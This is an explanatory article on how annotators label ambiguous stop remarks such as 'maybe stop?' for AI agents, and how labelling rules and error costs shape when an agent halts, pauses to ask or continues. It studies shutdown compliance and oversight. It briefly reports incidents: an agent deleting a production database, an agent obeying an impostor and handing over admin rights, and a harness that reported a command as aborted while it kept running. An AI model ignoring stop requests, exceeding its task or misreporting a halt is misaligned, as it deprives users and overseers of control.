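# Labelling ambiguous stop remarks for AI agents: annotator disagreement and unequal error costs

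## What an ambiguous stop remark is and how it becomes a training label

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task through a sequence of actions, such as running commands, editing files or clicking through web pages. It reads the result of each action before choosing the next. The person who set the task can usually write or speak to the agent while it works. An ambiguous stop remark is something a person says during the task, such as "hmm, wait" or "maybe stop?", that may or may not be a request to stop.

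How an agent responds to such a remark depends partly on its training, which needs labels. People called annotators create these labels by reading recorded remarks and marking what they think the speaker wanted. Annotators often disagree, and how the developer handles their disagreement can make the agent halt too readily or too rarely.

Suppose an agent is deleting old files and its user types "maybe stop?". Of ten annotators who later read the exchange, four say the user wants the agent to stop and six say the user does not.

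### Why "maybe stop?" has no single reading

The user may have already decided to stop and be softening the order out of politeness. Or the user may be unsure, perhaps because a file name looked recent and might not belong on the list. The remark could also be a question about whether the agent will stop after this folder, or the user could be thinking aloud.

People interpret the same hedge differently depending on the stakes. In *Tactful or Doubtful?*, Bonnefon and Villejoubert (2006) asked 810 adults in France to imagine a family doctor telling them that they would "possibly" develop a condition. When the condition was deafness, 60% thought the doctor was being tactful rather than unsure. Only 17.4% thought so for insomnia, which is about as common. Those who heard tact also took "possibly" to mean a higher probability. Bonnefon and Villejoubert list giving orders among the acts that speakers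 soften in this way, so "maybe stop?" might sound more like an order when the agent seems to be making a serious mistake. This extrapolates from medical news to requests, and from doctors to software users. Users may think a program has no feelings to spare, in which case "maybe" is more likely to express doubt.

The word "stop" is also ambiguous. *Richard* (2026), a voice system for running long tasks from a phone, has separate controls for ending the conversation, muting notifications and cancelling the task, because a person could mean any of these by "stop". The user in the example might want the agent to leave one folder alone, stop deleting entirely, or stop posting progress messages.

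A stop key avoids the ambiguity of a typed remark, though neither can restore a file that the agent has already deleted. According to the third-party *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), pressing Esc in Anthropic's coding agent stops the current response or command, while a typed message waits until any running commands finish and then goes to the model to interpret. A typed "maybe stop?" therefore reaches the agent later than a keypress would, and is still ambiguous. GitHub documents a similar control, Ctrl+C, which cancels the active operation at once if no further prompts are waiting.

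### Three actions and two errors

An agent that receives the remark can halt, continue, or pause and ask. Halting needs a strict definition because an agent could promise to stop but finish the folder first. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) counts an agent as stopped only if it issues no further commands after the request. An agent that pauses suspends the work, asks the speaker what the remark meant, and then resumes or halts depending on the answer.

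*SWE-chat* (2026) is a collection of real coding sessions in which agents sometimes pause to ask questions and users sometimes interrupt. In one session, a user asked for an edit to a README file, the text that introduces a software project, but the agent began running installation commands. The user interrupted and repeated the original request word for word. The user wanted the agent to stop running the commands but still make the edit, so even a firm interruption does not always mean the user wants to abandon the task.

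An agent makes a false halt when it halts although the speaker did not want it to, and a missed stop when it carries on although the speaker wanted it to halt. Any agent that has to guess will make some of each, so one error is weak evidence of how it usually behaves. Over-compliance is a tendency to halt too readily, which causes many false halts, and under-compliance is a tendency to halt too rarely, which causes many missed stops.

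In the deletion example, a false halt might waste a minute and make the user say "no, go on", whereas a missed stop might destroy files that nobody can recover. The ratio of those harms determines the halting threshold, which is the probability that the user wants a halt above which halting has the lower expected harm. Pausing to ask can prevent both errors, but it takes the user's attention, and if the user has left the desk, the pause lasts as long as a halt would.

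### From the remark to the trained agent

The first step is deciding what the annotators see. For *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten people who had worked on annotation teams. Many of the ten had found it particularly hard to choose the unit of annotation, for instance a sentence or a whole exchange. For "maybe stop?" the unit could be the two words alone, or the words plus the original instructions and the list of deletions so far. It could also include what the user typed next, which would decide many annotators' votes, but the agent will have to act without seeing it.

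Each annotator then answers, and the vote share is the fraction who label the remark as a request to halt, here 0.4. This is a proportion of annotators, so it does not mean there is a 40% probability that the user wants a halt. If all ten annotators thought there was a 40% chance that the user wanted a halt and had to choose yes or no, all ten would choose no and the vote share would be zero.

Next, the developer turns the ten votes into a training label. A forced single label records one answer per remark, usually the majority's, and discards the split, so "Maybe stop?" becomes "continue", just as it would if all ten votes had been for "continue". A soft label keeps the split as a target of 0.4 halt and 0.6 continue. A developer can also use a sampled label, drawing one of the ten votes at random each time the example comes up in training.

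Projects often force a single label onto an ambiguous item for convenience. Several of the people Harvey and colleagues interviewed believed that some of their items were truly ambiguous, but they needed a single "gold" label for the next step of their project. In *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025) argue that when annotators legitimately disagree, the distribution of votes is the correct target, not a noisy estimate of a single right answer. If the votes split 60–40, they prefer a model with 60% confidence in the majority label to one with complete certainty.

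Their argument concerns classifiers, which can simply output a probability such as 60%, whereas an agent must either delete the next file or not. A soft label keeps information that a forced label discards, but someone still has to choose the rule that turns the probability into an action.

The choice also affects people who did not label the remark, such as the owner of the files, who may not be one of the ten annotators. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, treat merging conflicting labels as a collective decision and note that people with a stake in the labels are typically not the annotators.

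There are then two main ways to train the model. Supervised fine-tuning gives the model the context and adjusts it to make a target response more probable. The forced label makes the next deletion command the target, while the soft label gives part of the weight to halting. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own responses, a scoring rule gives each one a numerical reward, and training makes highly rewarded responses more frequent.

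The reward can also reflect how annotators' votes were split. In *SHALA-LLM*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to state a probability for each possible label in emotion recognition and in natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. One reward rose as the stated probabilities approached the annotators' votes, while a comparison reward favoured high probability on the majority's label. Neither task required the model to act on its answer, so a developer of agents would still have to decide how much to reward an agent for halting when four people in ten wanted it to.

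If the form offers annotators only "halt" and "continue", no remark will be labelled as one where the agent should pause and ask a clarifying question, and the developer may not notice the omission. To include that response, the developer has to add it as a third option or treat a split vote as a reason to ask.

### "Does the speaker want a halt?" and "should the agent halt?"

The label depends as much on how the annotators' question is worded as on how their votes are counted. Annotators can be asked whether the speaker wants a halt, which is a question of fact, or whether the agent should halt, which is a judgement about what to do. An annotator who thinks the user was probably thinking aloud may still say the agent should halt, because losing files is worse than a short delay. That answer already includes the annotator's view of how bad each error would be. In the four-to-six vote on "maybe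 stop?", the annotators were answering the factual question.

In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) measured how much this sort of change affects labels. They invented four rules: a dress code, a school meal policy, a code for dogs in apartment buildings and guidelines for forum comments. For each rule, they collected 2,000 images or texts and had two groups label them, with 20 people from each group labelling every item. One group marked whether an item had certain features, such as high sugar content in a meal, without seeing the rule. The researchers counted the item as a violation if it had any of those features. The other group saw the rule and judged directly whether the item broke it.

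The factual group's answers produced more violations under all four rules, although the two procedures should logically agree. The difference averaged less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments and 15 to 20 points for meals and pets. The gap was generally wider on contested items. Among meals that divided the factual group, about 63% received significantly different labels under the two conditions. Telling the factual group what the features were for did not remove the difference. Models trained on the factual labels also wrongly reported violations more often when tested against people's direct judgements, and the loss of accuracy was comparable to corrupting 20 to 40% of the training labels.

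One interpretation, which Balagopalan and colleagues suggest but did not test, is that people give the benefit of the doubt when a wrong "violation" label could harm someone. If that is right, the gap may not run in the same direction for stop remarks. Annotators worried about deleted files would choose "should halt" more often than "wants a halt", but they might choose it less often if the agent were two minutes from finishing a harmless summary. The size of the gap is also uncertain, because the experimenters deliberately avoided features that depend on a person's intent, and what a speaker wants is entirely a question of intent.

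A developer who collects "should" answers and then adds a penalty for missed stops counts the same error cost twice, which pushes the agent toward over-compliance. Asking annotators what the speaker wants keeps the estimate of meaning separate from the error costs, which the developer can then set openly.

### Carelessness, missing context and real ambiguity

Annotators can split four to six because some were careless, perhaps reacting to the word "stop" without reading on. They may also have lacked context, such as the fact that the agent had just reached a folder of current work. Or the remark may be ambiguous enough that a careful reader with everything on the screen could still take it either way. Annotators also disagree when the instructions are vague, for example about whether a ten-second pause counts as a halt. Differences in their values divide them too, especially when they are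 asked what the agent should do.

In at least one well-controlled dataset, carelessness explains almost none of the disagreement between annotators, so it would not justify discarding the minority votes. Sandri, Leonardelli and colleagues (2023), in *Why Don't You Do It Right?*, examined tweets that five crowd workers had labelled as offensive or not. The workers had split three to two on 1,518 of them, as they did on "maybe stop?". A trained linguist attributed 996 of these splits mainly to the workers' differing sensibilities and beliefs, 302 to ambiguity, 218 to missing information and 2 to carelessness.

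Those figures need careful reading because poor workers had been screened out of the dataset, and the linguist inferred causes from the text without questioning anyone. A second linguist agreed only moderately with the first on a sample. Whether a tweet is offensive also depends more on taste than whether a user wanted the agent to stop, so personal sensibility should explain less of the disagreement over stop remarks.

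A developer can partly separate the causes of disagreement by testing for them. Careless answers tend to change when the same annotator sees the item again, though Harvey and colleagues cite a count in which only 56 of more than 80,000 language technology papers reported such a test. Collecting more votes also helps, because random mistakes average out. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) cites earlier work on natural language inference in which disagreement persisted as ratings accumulated, so noise alone could not explain it.

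Extra context may do little to help annotators agree on how to label hesitant speech. In *Characterizing Language Use in a Collaborative Situated Game*, Tomlin, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had four annotators label 176 remarks by pairs of people solving puzzles in a video game. Adding audio and video to the transcript did not raise the annotators' agreement about how uncertain a speaker was.

The remedies differ, and the wrong one can mistrain the agent. Harvey and colleagues use "ambiguity" only for unclear instructions and "impossibility" for items with too little information to decide, which they suggest reprocessing or filtering out. Filtering out every remark like "maybe stop?" would leave the agent with no training on such remarks when it meets them in use. If annotators disagreed because of carelessness, a soft label teaches the agent more doubt than the remark warrants. Forcing a single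 label on a truly ambiguous remark teaches the agent to be more certain than the annotators were as a group.

No published experiment appears to have trained agents on different labelings of the same hesitant stop remarks and counted the resulting false halts and missed stops. The relevant evidence comes from studies of how people hedge and how annotators vote, training experiments on other tasks with soft labels or unequal error costs, and tests of current agents.

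Two experiments use similar methods, but neither involves a remark from a user. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) trains coding agents on stop and continue labels, where "stop" means that the task is finished. *Settle* (2026) compares two rules for labelling the point at which a model should stop reasoning. In one set of training data, the rules gave different labels at 632 of 39,649 points.

Tests of agents tend to use wording that leaves little to interpret. A direct request in *ShutdownMod* (2026) reads "Stop now, please. Do not continue with the task." In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) send web agents mid-task messages that add, revise or withdraw a requirement. They kept only messages that changed the correct answer. A "maybe stop?" from someone thinking aloud would not have met that condition.

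## How unequal error costs set the point at which an agent should halt

An agent that reads "maybe stop?" must act before it knows what the user meant. Let p be the probability that the user wants a halt, F the cost of a false halt and M the cost of a missed stop. Halting is a mistake only if the user wanted the work to go on, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × F. Continuing is a mistake only if the user wanted a halt, so its expected cost is p × M. Halting is the cheaper action when

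(1 − p) × F < p × M, which rearranges to p > F / (F + M).

The fraction on the right is the halting threshold. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived it for any program that sorts cases into two classes and whose errors have unequal costs. Elkan notes that it can be rational to act on the less probable reading. For example, a bank may refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate, because approving a fraudulent one would cost much more than refusing a legitimate one. *Optimal Stopping in Sequential Clinical Prediction* (2026) uses the same formula to decide whether to treat a patient.

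Only the ratio of the two costs affects the decision. Dividing through by F turns the threshold into 1 / (1 + M/F), so an agent with costs of 900 and 100 should behave the same as one with costs of 9 and 1. The table shows three cases in which the agent estimates p at 0.4.

| Situation | Cost of a missed stop | Cost of a false halt | Halting threshold | Expected cost of halting | Expected cost of continuing | Cheaper action |
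|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal costs | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | Continue |
| Deleting files | 9 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 3.6 | Halt |
| Urgent repair | 1 | 4 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 0.4 | Continue |

In the third case, the agent might be restoring a shop's payment system. The shop loses sales every minute the agent is idle, while a few more minutes of unwanted repair do little harm.

The formula needs a calibrated probability, meaning that about four in ten of the remarks to which the agent assigns 0.4 should come from speakers who want a halt. A developer might use the annotators' vote share as a rough substitute. With a threshold of 0.1, an imprecise estimate hardly matters for "maybe stop?", since any estimate above 0.1 leads to the same action. It matters more for a murmured "hmm", where estimates of 0.05 and 0.15 lead to different actions.

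Standard learning methods aim to maximize accuracy, which Elkan notes amounts to a probability threshold of 0.5. An agent trained this way treats a missed stop and a needless halt as equally bad unless its labels or training weights make one count more than the other.

### When it is cheaper to pause and ask

The agent can also pause its work and ask, much as a classifier can abstain from labelling an item. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, gave the best rule for when a pattern recognition system should abstain. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* states the rule: abstain when the expected cost of the best guess exceeds the cost of abstaining.

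Suppose that asking costs 0.3 in the file deletion case. Continuing has an expected cost of 9p, which exceeds 0.3 when p is above 0.033. Halting has an expected cost of 1 − p, which exceeds 0.3 when p is below 0.7. Asking therefore has the lowest expected cost when p is between 0.033 and 0.7. At p = 0.4, it costs half as much as halting. The option to ask also raises the threshold for halting outright from 0.1 to 0.7.

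A question can cost too much to be worth asking at any p. The expected cost of the agent's best guess is highest at the halting threshold, where halting and continuing both cost F × M / (F + M). A question that costs this much or more is never worth asking. For costs of 9 and 1, the limit is 0.9. The limit stays below F however large M becomes, so even when a missed stop would be a disaster, the agent should halt rather than ask a question that costs as much as a false halt.

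This arithmetic assumes that the reply makes the user's intent clear, but the user may answer "not sure, what have you deleted so far?" *CATWAY* (2026), a study of robots that receive unclear instructions, proposes a method with a fixed cost of asking, and also tests a variant that adds the expected cost of the decision after the reply. With that later cost included, asking is best only if the reply lowers the expected cost of the decision by more than the cost of asking. In the deletion example, if later mistakes add 0.2 on average, the total cost of asking is 0.5, and asking is best only when the probability that the user meant stop is between 0.056 and 0.5.

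Waiting for an answer also makes asking less worthwhile. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models agents that share a person's limited attention, and assigns each question a fixed penalty plus a penalty for each period spent waiting for the answer. With a fixed penalty of 0.1 and a waiting penalty of 0.1 per minute, a two-minute wait gives the total of 0.3 used above. An eight-minute wait brings the total to 0.9, where asking stops being worthwhile. Someone who has just typed "maybe stop?" is probably still at the keyboard, so the wait should usually be short unless the message sat in a queue while a long command ran.

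In the same model, an agent can search for the answer itself and ask the person only after a certain number of failed searches. An agent deleting files could check the dates in the next folder before interrupting anyone, as long as it deletes nothing while it checks.

If the agent asks but keeps working, harm can build up before the user replies. Suppose half of the missed-stop cost would arise in that time. No work is delayed, so asking costs only the 0.1 fee, but the expected harm adds 4.5p. At p = 0.4 the total is 1.9, more than six times the cost of pausing to ask and three times the cost of halting. Asking without pausing is better than pausing to ask only when p is below about 0.044. It makes more sense when the work done in the meantime is harmless, such as listing the remaining files. An agent trained on a label that reads only "ask" would not learn which of the two actions to take.

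### What makes each error expensive

A missed stop does the most harm when the next action cannot be undone. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt dangerous machines and AI systems, describes six ways a stop can fail. In one, an agent sells off an investment portfolio faster than its owner can read the confirmations, and reversing a completed trade is slow, costly and incomplete. A stop can save only the holdings the agent has not yet sold, so M should count only the harm that a halt could still prevent. In another scenario, an agent diverts power away from a country's desalination plants, and the water stays off after the agent halts because the plants take days to recover.

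Costs can differ from one action to the next within a single task. In Elkan's card example, a bank loses the full amount of a fraudulent payment it approves and earns 2% on a legitimate one. It gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent payment and loses $20 by refusing a legitimate one. The bank should therefore refuse a $100 payment once the probability of fraud passes about 15%, and a $10,000 payment once it passes about 2%. The stakes change similarly for an agent that empties a cache and then starts on a folder of contracts, so its halting threshold should fall when it reaches the contracts.

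When the agent does not know what is in the next folder, M is an average over the possibilities. *PRISM* (2026), a method for deciding when an assistant should offer unrequested help, similarly multiplies the cost of withholding help by the probability that the user needs it. If there is a one in three chance that the folder holds current work, and deleting it would cost 9 in that case and 0 otherwise, then M is 3 and the threshold rises from 0.1 to 0.25.

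An estimate of M that considers only the next action can be too small. In another of Perez's scenarios, an assistant drifts from its assigned task through a series of reasonable steps, none of which would justify a stop by itself. A better estimate of M covers everything the agent will do before the user next has a real chance to intervene.

That interval depends on how people deploy the agent. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, analysed 695 reported incidents and concluded that what a user can stop or undo depends on the deployment as well as the model. One company founder did not learn that a coding agent was deleting a production database until the deletion was complete. Public incident reports over-represent dramatic failures, so they cannot show how often this happens. They do show that the same model's errors can do much more harm in some settings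 than in others.

The harm from a false halt depends first on how much work it throws away. An agent that deletes files one by one can resume where it left off, but one that kills a six-hour computation in the fifth hour may have to start again. The harm also depends on whether the user is present. A user at the desk can type "go on" within seconds, but a false halt on Friday evening may leave the work idle until Monday. An absent user also cannot repeat a stop request that the agent missed, so absence makes both errors worse and can move the threshold for halting in either direction.

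A halt can also leave work half finished, which does some harm even when the user wanted the agent to stop. Perez compares an escalator, which anyone can usually stop safely, with a chemical plant, where an abrupt shutdown can release the heat and pressure that the process normally contains. Operators shut a plant down in a set order. An agent that halts abruptly might similarly leave a database with half its records in a new format.

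Elkan's full formula accounts for this by comparing each error with the correct decision in the same situation. Suppose that any halt in the deletion example leaves a mess that costs 2 to clean up. An unwanted halt then costs 3 and a wanted one costs 2, while a missed stop costs 9, so the threshold rises from 0.1 to 0.3. If the mess costs 9 or more, halting immediately never has the lower cost, even when the user certainly wants a halt. The agent should then bring the work to a safe point first. This is hard to reconcile with the strict definition of stopping as issuing no further commands, so a developer who wants a controlled wind-down has to define which closing commands count as part of the halt.

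Such costs are easy to count inconsistently. Elkan found an example in a well-known set of German loan records, where the published cost to a bank is 1 for turning away a good customer and 0 for turning away a bad one, even though refusing the loan produces the same cash flow in both cases. The lost profit is already counted as a benefit of lending to the good customer, so it should not be counted again as a penalty for refusing. A developer makes the same mistake by rewarding an agent for finishing a task and then penalizing it separately for the unfinished task after a false halt.

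The calculation also assumes that a halt takes effect. In *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, Joshi (2026) tested a harness, the program that carries out a model's commands, by pressing Ctrl-C during a 30-second command. The harness was running in a mode that handles a single request and then exits. It immediately reported the command as "aborted before completion", but in all three runs the command kept running and completed its changes. This was Joshi's own harness, and other programs may behave differently. If the command already running accounts for half of the harm in the deletion example, a halt can prevent only 4.5 of the 9, and the threshold rises to about 0.18. The false report is also a risk, because a user who believes the command has ended has no reason to stop it another way.

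*A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) distinguishes an agent's attempt to stop from a stop that the surrounding software carries out. A stop can therefore be missed because the agent did not try to stop or because the software let the command keep running. Lowering the halting threshold can fix the first fault but not the second.

### Published rules on stop requests, read as costs

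Microsoft released a draft Humanist Code of Conduct for its own AI models in September 2026. The draft would require the models never to resist correction or shutdown and to treat any breach of the code as a failure, according to The Indian Express in *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control*. Microsoft was not yet using the draft in training, Woollacott (2026) reported in *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*. The company planned to revise it after a public consultation and use the result to guide model development from 2027.

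In terms of error costs, "never" means that no amount of unfinished work can justify ignoring a shutdown order. But the cost ratio hardly matters when the order is clear. An agent that is 99% sure it has been told to stop (p = 0.99) should halt unless a false halt is at least 99 times as costly as a missed stop. The rule settles cases where the agent understands the request and would prefer to finish, but it gives little guidance on a remark the agent might have misunderstood.

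Extending "never" to hesitant remarks would have odd results. If a missed stop were infinitely bad, the halting threshold would fall to zero, and the agent would have to halt at any remark with the slightest chance of being a stop request. If it could ask instead, and asking were 0.3 times as bad as a needless halt, it would halt when the probability of a stop request was above 0.7, ask about every other such remark, and never simply continue. The reported wording does not demand this, because an agent that pauses to find out what "maybe stop?" meant is not resisting anything.

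The EU's AI Act takes more account of the damage an abrupt halt can do. As Perez explains, it requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or similar procedure that lets them "come to a halt in a safe state". But the Act doesn't specify who may order a halt, on what evidence, or what follows if the halt was a mistake. Perez surveyed 40 AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam and found binding requirements on stopping in only seven.

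A written rule may also fail to change behaviour. Airline pilots are supposed to abandon a landing when the approach becomes unstable, but Perez cites a Flight Safety Foundation project that found they do so in only about 3% of cases. Language models may behave differently from pilots, but this gap is a reason to test how an agent responds to stop remarks rather than infer it from its developer's code of conduct.

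### Who should set the ratio

The simplest policy is to assign a missed stop the same high cost in every situation. Its main advantage is that the agent does not have to judge the stakes. Users often speak up because the agent has misunderstood something, such as which files are old, and an agent that has misunderstood the task will probably also misjudge the harm of continuing. The policy also makes the agent predictable, since users learn that even a half-hearted objection will stop it.

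People may also be slow to use a stop control, which makes a hesitant remark more significant when it comes. Perez describes a man who was trapped at the foot of an escalator in a station near Boston in February 2026. Riders passed for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and the man later died. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons. When the same escalator caught another person in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. Two incidents cannot prove that the campaign worked, and a bystander in a station is in a different position from a user watching an agent work on their files. But the case suggests that silence is weak evidence that people are happy for a machine to continue.

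Opponents of a uniformly high cost for missed stop requests reply that needless halts would make agents useless. Suppose each of 100 remarks has a 5% chance of being a real stop request, a missed request costs 9, and a needless halt costs 1. Continuing every time has an expected cost of 45, while halting every time has an expected cost of 95. If a developer set M, the cost of a missed request, at 99 to be safe, the agent would halt at all 100 remarks, and the true expected cost would be more than twice that of continuing.

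Asking about each remark would cost only 30 in total, but a hundred questions may change how the user answers. Joshi warns that a harness which requests approval for too many harmless commands "trains people to click yes". This warning is a designer's judgement rather than a measured result. If it is right, the user starts typing "go on" without reading the questions, and the replies no longer help the agent decide. Under the condition in *CATWAY*, asking then has no value, however low its cost.

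Fear of needless stops can also weaken a safeguard. Washington's transit authority once avoided publicising the stop buttons on its escalators because officials worried that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It ordered prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider. Companies whose agents stop too readily could similarly hide the stop control or train the agents to discount interruptions.

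Halting on slight evidence also gives power to people who should not have it. Perez recounts a case in which an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed its administrator privileges to a stranger who had changed their display name to match the owner's. Checking who was speaking would have prevented this more reliably than raising the halting threshold, which would also have made the agent slower to obey its real owner.

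A better response to false halts is often to make them less disruptive. Washington's escalators had a gentle stop for ordinary use that slowed the steps over up to 60 inches so that riders kept their footing. An agent that saves its progress before each step and resumes on a single word similarly lowers F. The developer can then set a low threshold without making the agent tiresome to use.

If the ratio should vary, someone has to choose it. A developer can apply one policy to every user and test it before release, but cannot know whether a particular customer keeps backups. The company deploying the agent does know this, and Wang and colleagues' findings support giving it a say because its choices determine what users can still undo. But its interests may differ from theirs. Perez observes that the party that profits from an AI system's continued operation may have no incentive to interrupt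 it. Users can say in advance that a database migration must not stop halfway, and they bear many of the costs of errors, but not all. Wang and colleagues include an incident in which an agent took an Amazon cloud service offline in mainland China for about thirteen hours, affecting people who had never used the agent.

Perez wants the law to decide who may stop a system, on what evidence, and who is liable for a wrongful halt. Liability would change companies' costs, though the law would not produce a number for each remark. Asking annotators whether the agent should halt leaves the choice to them, which is harder to defend because nobody records the cost ratio each one applies.

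The case for a fixed, high missed-stop cost is strongest for irreversible actions, because a mistaken estimate by the agent does permanent harm. A developer could set a minimum ratio for those actions and let deployers and users raise it. Users could choose a lower ratio for recoverable work. The agent would still have to recognise which actions are irreversible, but that judgement is usually easier to check than an estimate of how much harm each action would do.

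## What each labelling rule teaches an agent, worked through with numbers

In the file deletion example, a missed stop costs 9 and a false halt costs 1. If the vote share of 0.4 for "maybe stop?" is also the probability that the user wants a halt, halting has the lower expected cost. But a trained agent does not automatically compare those costs. It learns a probability of halting from its labels, and different labelling rules turn the same ten votes into very different probabilities.

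Supervised fine-tuning usually minimises log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the target. Let q be the probability that the agent halts after this remark, and t the weight that the label puts on halting. The loss is

−t log q − (1 − t) log(1 − q).

This has a single minimum, at q = t, so an agent with enough capacity and training will halt with probability t. This is why Singh and colleagues expect a model trained on soft labels to reproduce the annotators' split.

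### Four rules applied to the same ten votes

A forced majority label sets t to 0, and a soft label sets it to 0.4. A cost-weighted soft label multiplies each side's share of the vote by the cost of ignoring that side when it is right, then rescales so the two weights sum to 1. Halting gets 0.4 × 9 = 3.6 and continuing gets 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, so t is 3.6 / (3.6 + 0.6), or about 0.857. *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) derives the same formula for classifiers trained with a weighted log loss. A fourth rule, "halt if any annotator says so", sets t to 1.

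Suppose the agent then halts at random with probability q. It makes a false halt with probability 0.6q and misses a stop with probability 0.4(1 − q), so its expected cost is 0.6q + 3.6(1 − q), or 3.6 − 3q. The error counts in the table are for an agent that samples its actions this way.

| Labelling rule | Learned probability of halting | False halts per 100 remarks | Missed stops per 100 remarks | Expected cost if the agent samples its action | Expected cost if it always takes the likelier action |
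|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 0 | 0 | 40 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Soft label | 0.4 | 24 | 24 | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| Cost-weighted soft label | 0.857 | 51 | 6 | 1.03 | 0.6 |
| Any annotator | 1 | 60 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

An agent that always takes the likelier action never halts when its probability of halting is 0.4 and always halts when it is 0.857. So a developer can keep the annotators' split, deploy the agent with settings that favour its most probable response, and get the behaviour that the majority label would have produced. Intermediate settings have part of this effect. For example, a sampling temperature of 0.5, which squares the probabilities and rescales them, lowers 0.4 to 0.31.

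The cost-weighted label works well at any split of the votes if the agent takes the likelier action. The label gives halting more than half the weight when 9p > 1 − p, that is, when p is above the halting threshold of 0.1.

Sampling has another drawback if the agent decides afresh before every deletion while the remark is in its context. With a 0.4 chance of halting each time, it has a 92% chance of halting by the fifth deletion. The soft label would then produce an agent that nearly always halts, but often after deleting more files.

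The any-annotator rule does well here because missed stops have a high cost and four votes are enough evidence to justify halting. It does badly when annotators make mistakes. If each one independently marks "halt" on 2% of harmless remarks, at least one of ten will do so 18% of the time, and at least one of fifty 64% of the time. Hiring more annotators would therefore make the agent halt more often on harmless remarks. The rule also ignores costs. In the urgent repair case, where a false halt costs 4 and a missed stop 1, it still teaches the agent to halt, at an expected cost of 2.4, when continuing would have an expected cost of 0.4. The cost-weighted label in that case is 0.4 / (0.4 + 2.4), or 0.14, which makes continuing the likelier action.

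### Why sampled labels and soft labels have the same target

Training software that accepts only one label per example can still use sampled labels, drawn afresh from the votes. With probability 0.4 the draw is "halt" and the loss is −log q. With probability 0.6 it is "continue" and the loss is −log(1 − q). The expected loss is

0.4 × (−log q) + 0.6 × (−log(1 − q)),

which is exactly the soft-label loss. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, prove this for any number of labels. If label k has vote share pₖ and the model gives it probability qₖ, a draw produces the loss −log qₖ with probability pₖ. The average over draws is therefore the sum of −pₖ log qₖ, and that sum is the definition of the soft-label loss.

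The two methods also push the model in the same direction on average. The slope of the loss with respect to the model's raw score for halting is q minus the label. When q = 0.5, drawing "halt" gives a slope of −0.5 and drawing "continue" gives +0.5. Weighted by their probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, these slopes average 0.1, which equals the soft label's slope of 0.5 − 0.4.

Individual steps differ, though. Once q reaches 0.4, the soft label stops pushing it, while sampled labels keep pushing it by −0.6 or +0.4. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh show that this extra variance grows with annotators' disagreement, so it is largest on remarks like "maybe stop?".

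The equivalence depends on redrawing the label. If the developer draws it once at the start and keeps it, the remark has a single forced label chosen at random. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh tested this on images with many votes each. The loss against the full vote distribution was 0.503 when they redrew labels on every pass through the data, and 0.669 when they kept them for 50 passes. They also tried using the recorded votes in shuffled order, so that with ten votes, ten passes use each vote once.

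Neither method helps much with an individual remark if fine-tuning lasts only one or two passes, because the agent sees only one or two of that remark's votes. The averaging has to come from many similar remarks in the data.

### Reinforcement learning does not reproduce the split

Now suppose the agent produces its own action and earns a reward of 1 if the action matches a randomly drawn vote, and 0 otherwise. Halting earns 0.4 on average and continuing earns 0.6. An agent that halts with probability q earns 0.4q + 0.6(1 − q), or 0.6 − 0.2q, which is highest at q = 0. The best policy is therefore never to halt, even though the votes and the sampling are the same as before. Log loss heavily penalizes a model for giving a tiny probability to something that then happens. This reward has no such penalty, so halting some of the time only lowers the agent's average.

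*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) argues that the collapse comes mainly from the objective itself rather than from poor exploration. In its analysis, each outcome's effect on the model's update is multiplied by that outcome's current probability, so an outcome that becomes more probable than the others receives ever larger updates.

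Developers usually add a penalty for drifting from a reference model, typically the model as it was before reinforcement learning. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), which is about rewards learned from human comparisons, includes a theorem that without this penalty, all probability goes to the highest-reward response.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives that, with the penalty, the best policy gives each action a probability proportional to its probability under the reference model times exp(reward/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. If the reference model halts half the time and β is 0.1, rewards of 0.4 for halting and 0.6 for continuing give a halting probability of about 0.12.

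A developer could set β to about 0.49, which would bring that figure back to 0.4. But that setting would turn a vote share of 0.1 into a halting probability of 0.17, so no single β reproduces every vote split.

Training on comparisons widens the split further. Annotators choose between two responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the agent learns to score well on the reward model. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove that the best policy raises each response's share of the preferences to the power 1/β. They report that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. With β at 0.1 and a neutral reference model, a 40% preference for halting gives odds of 0.4¹⁰ to 0.6¹⁰, so the agent halts 1.7% of the time.

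Sinha and colleagues' remedy is to divide each reward by the current probability of its outcome, which would bring the halting probability back to 0.4. Slocum and colleagues' remedy is to split the penalty into two parts so that developers can control variety separately. Both suit tasks where variety is valuable, such as writing stories. An agent deleting files gains nothing from variety, since its average loss is 2.4 if it halts 40% of the time and 0.6 if it always halts.

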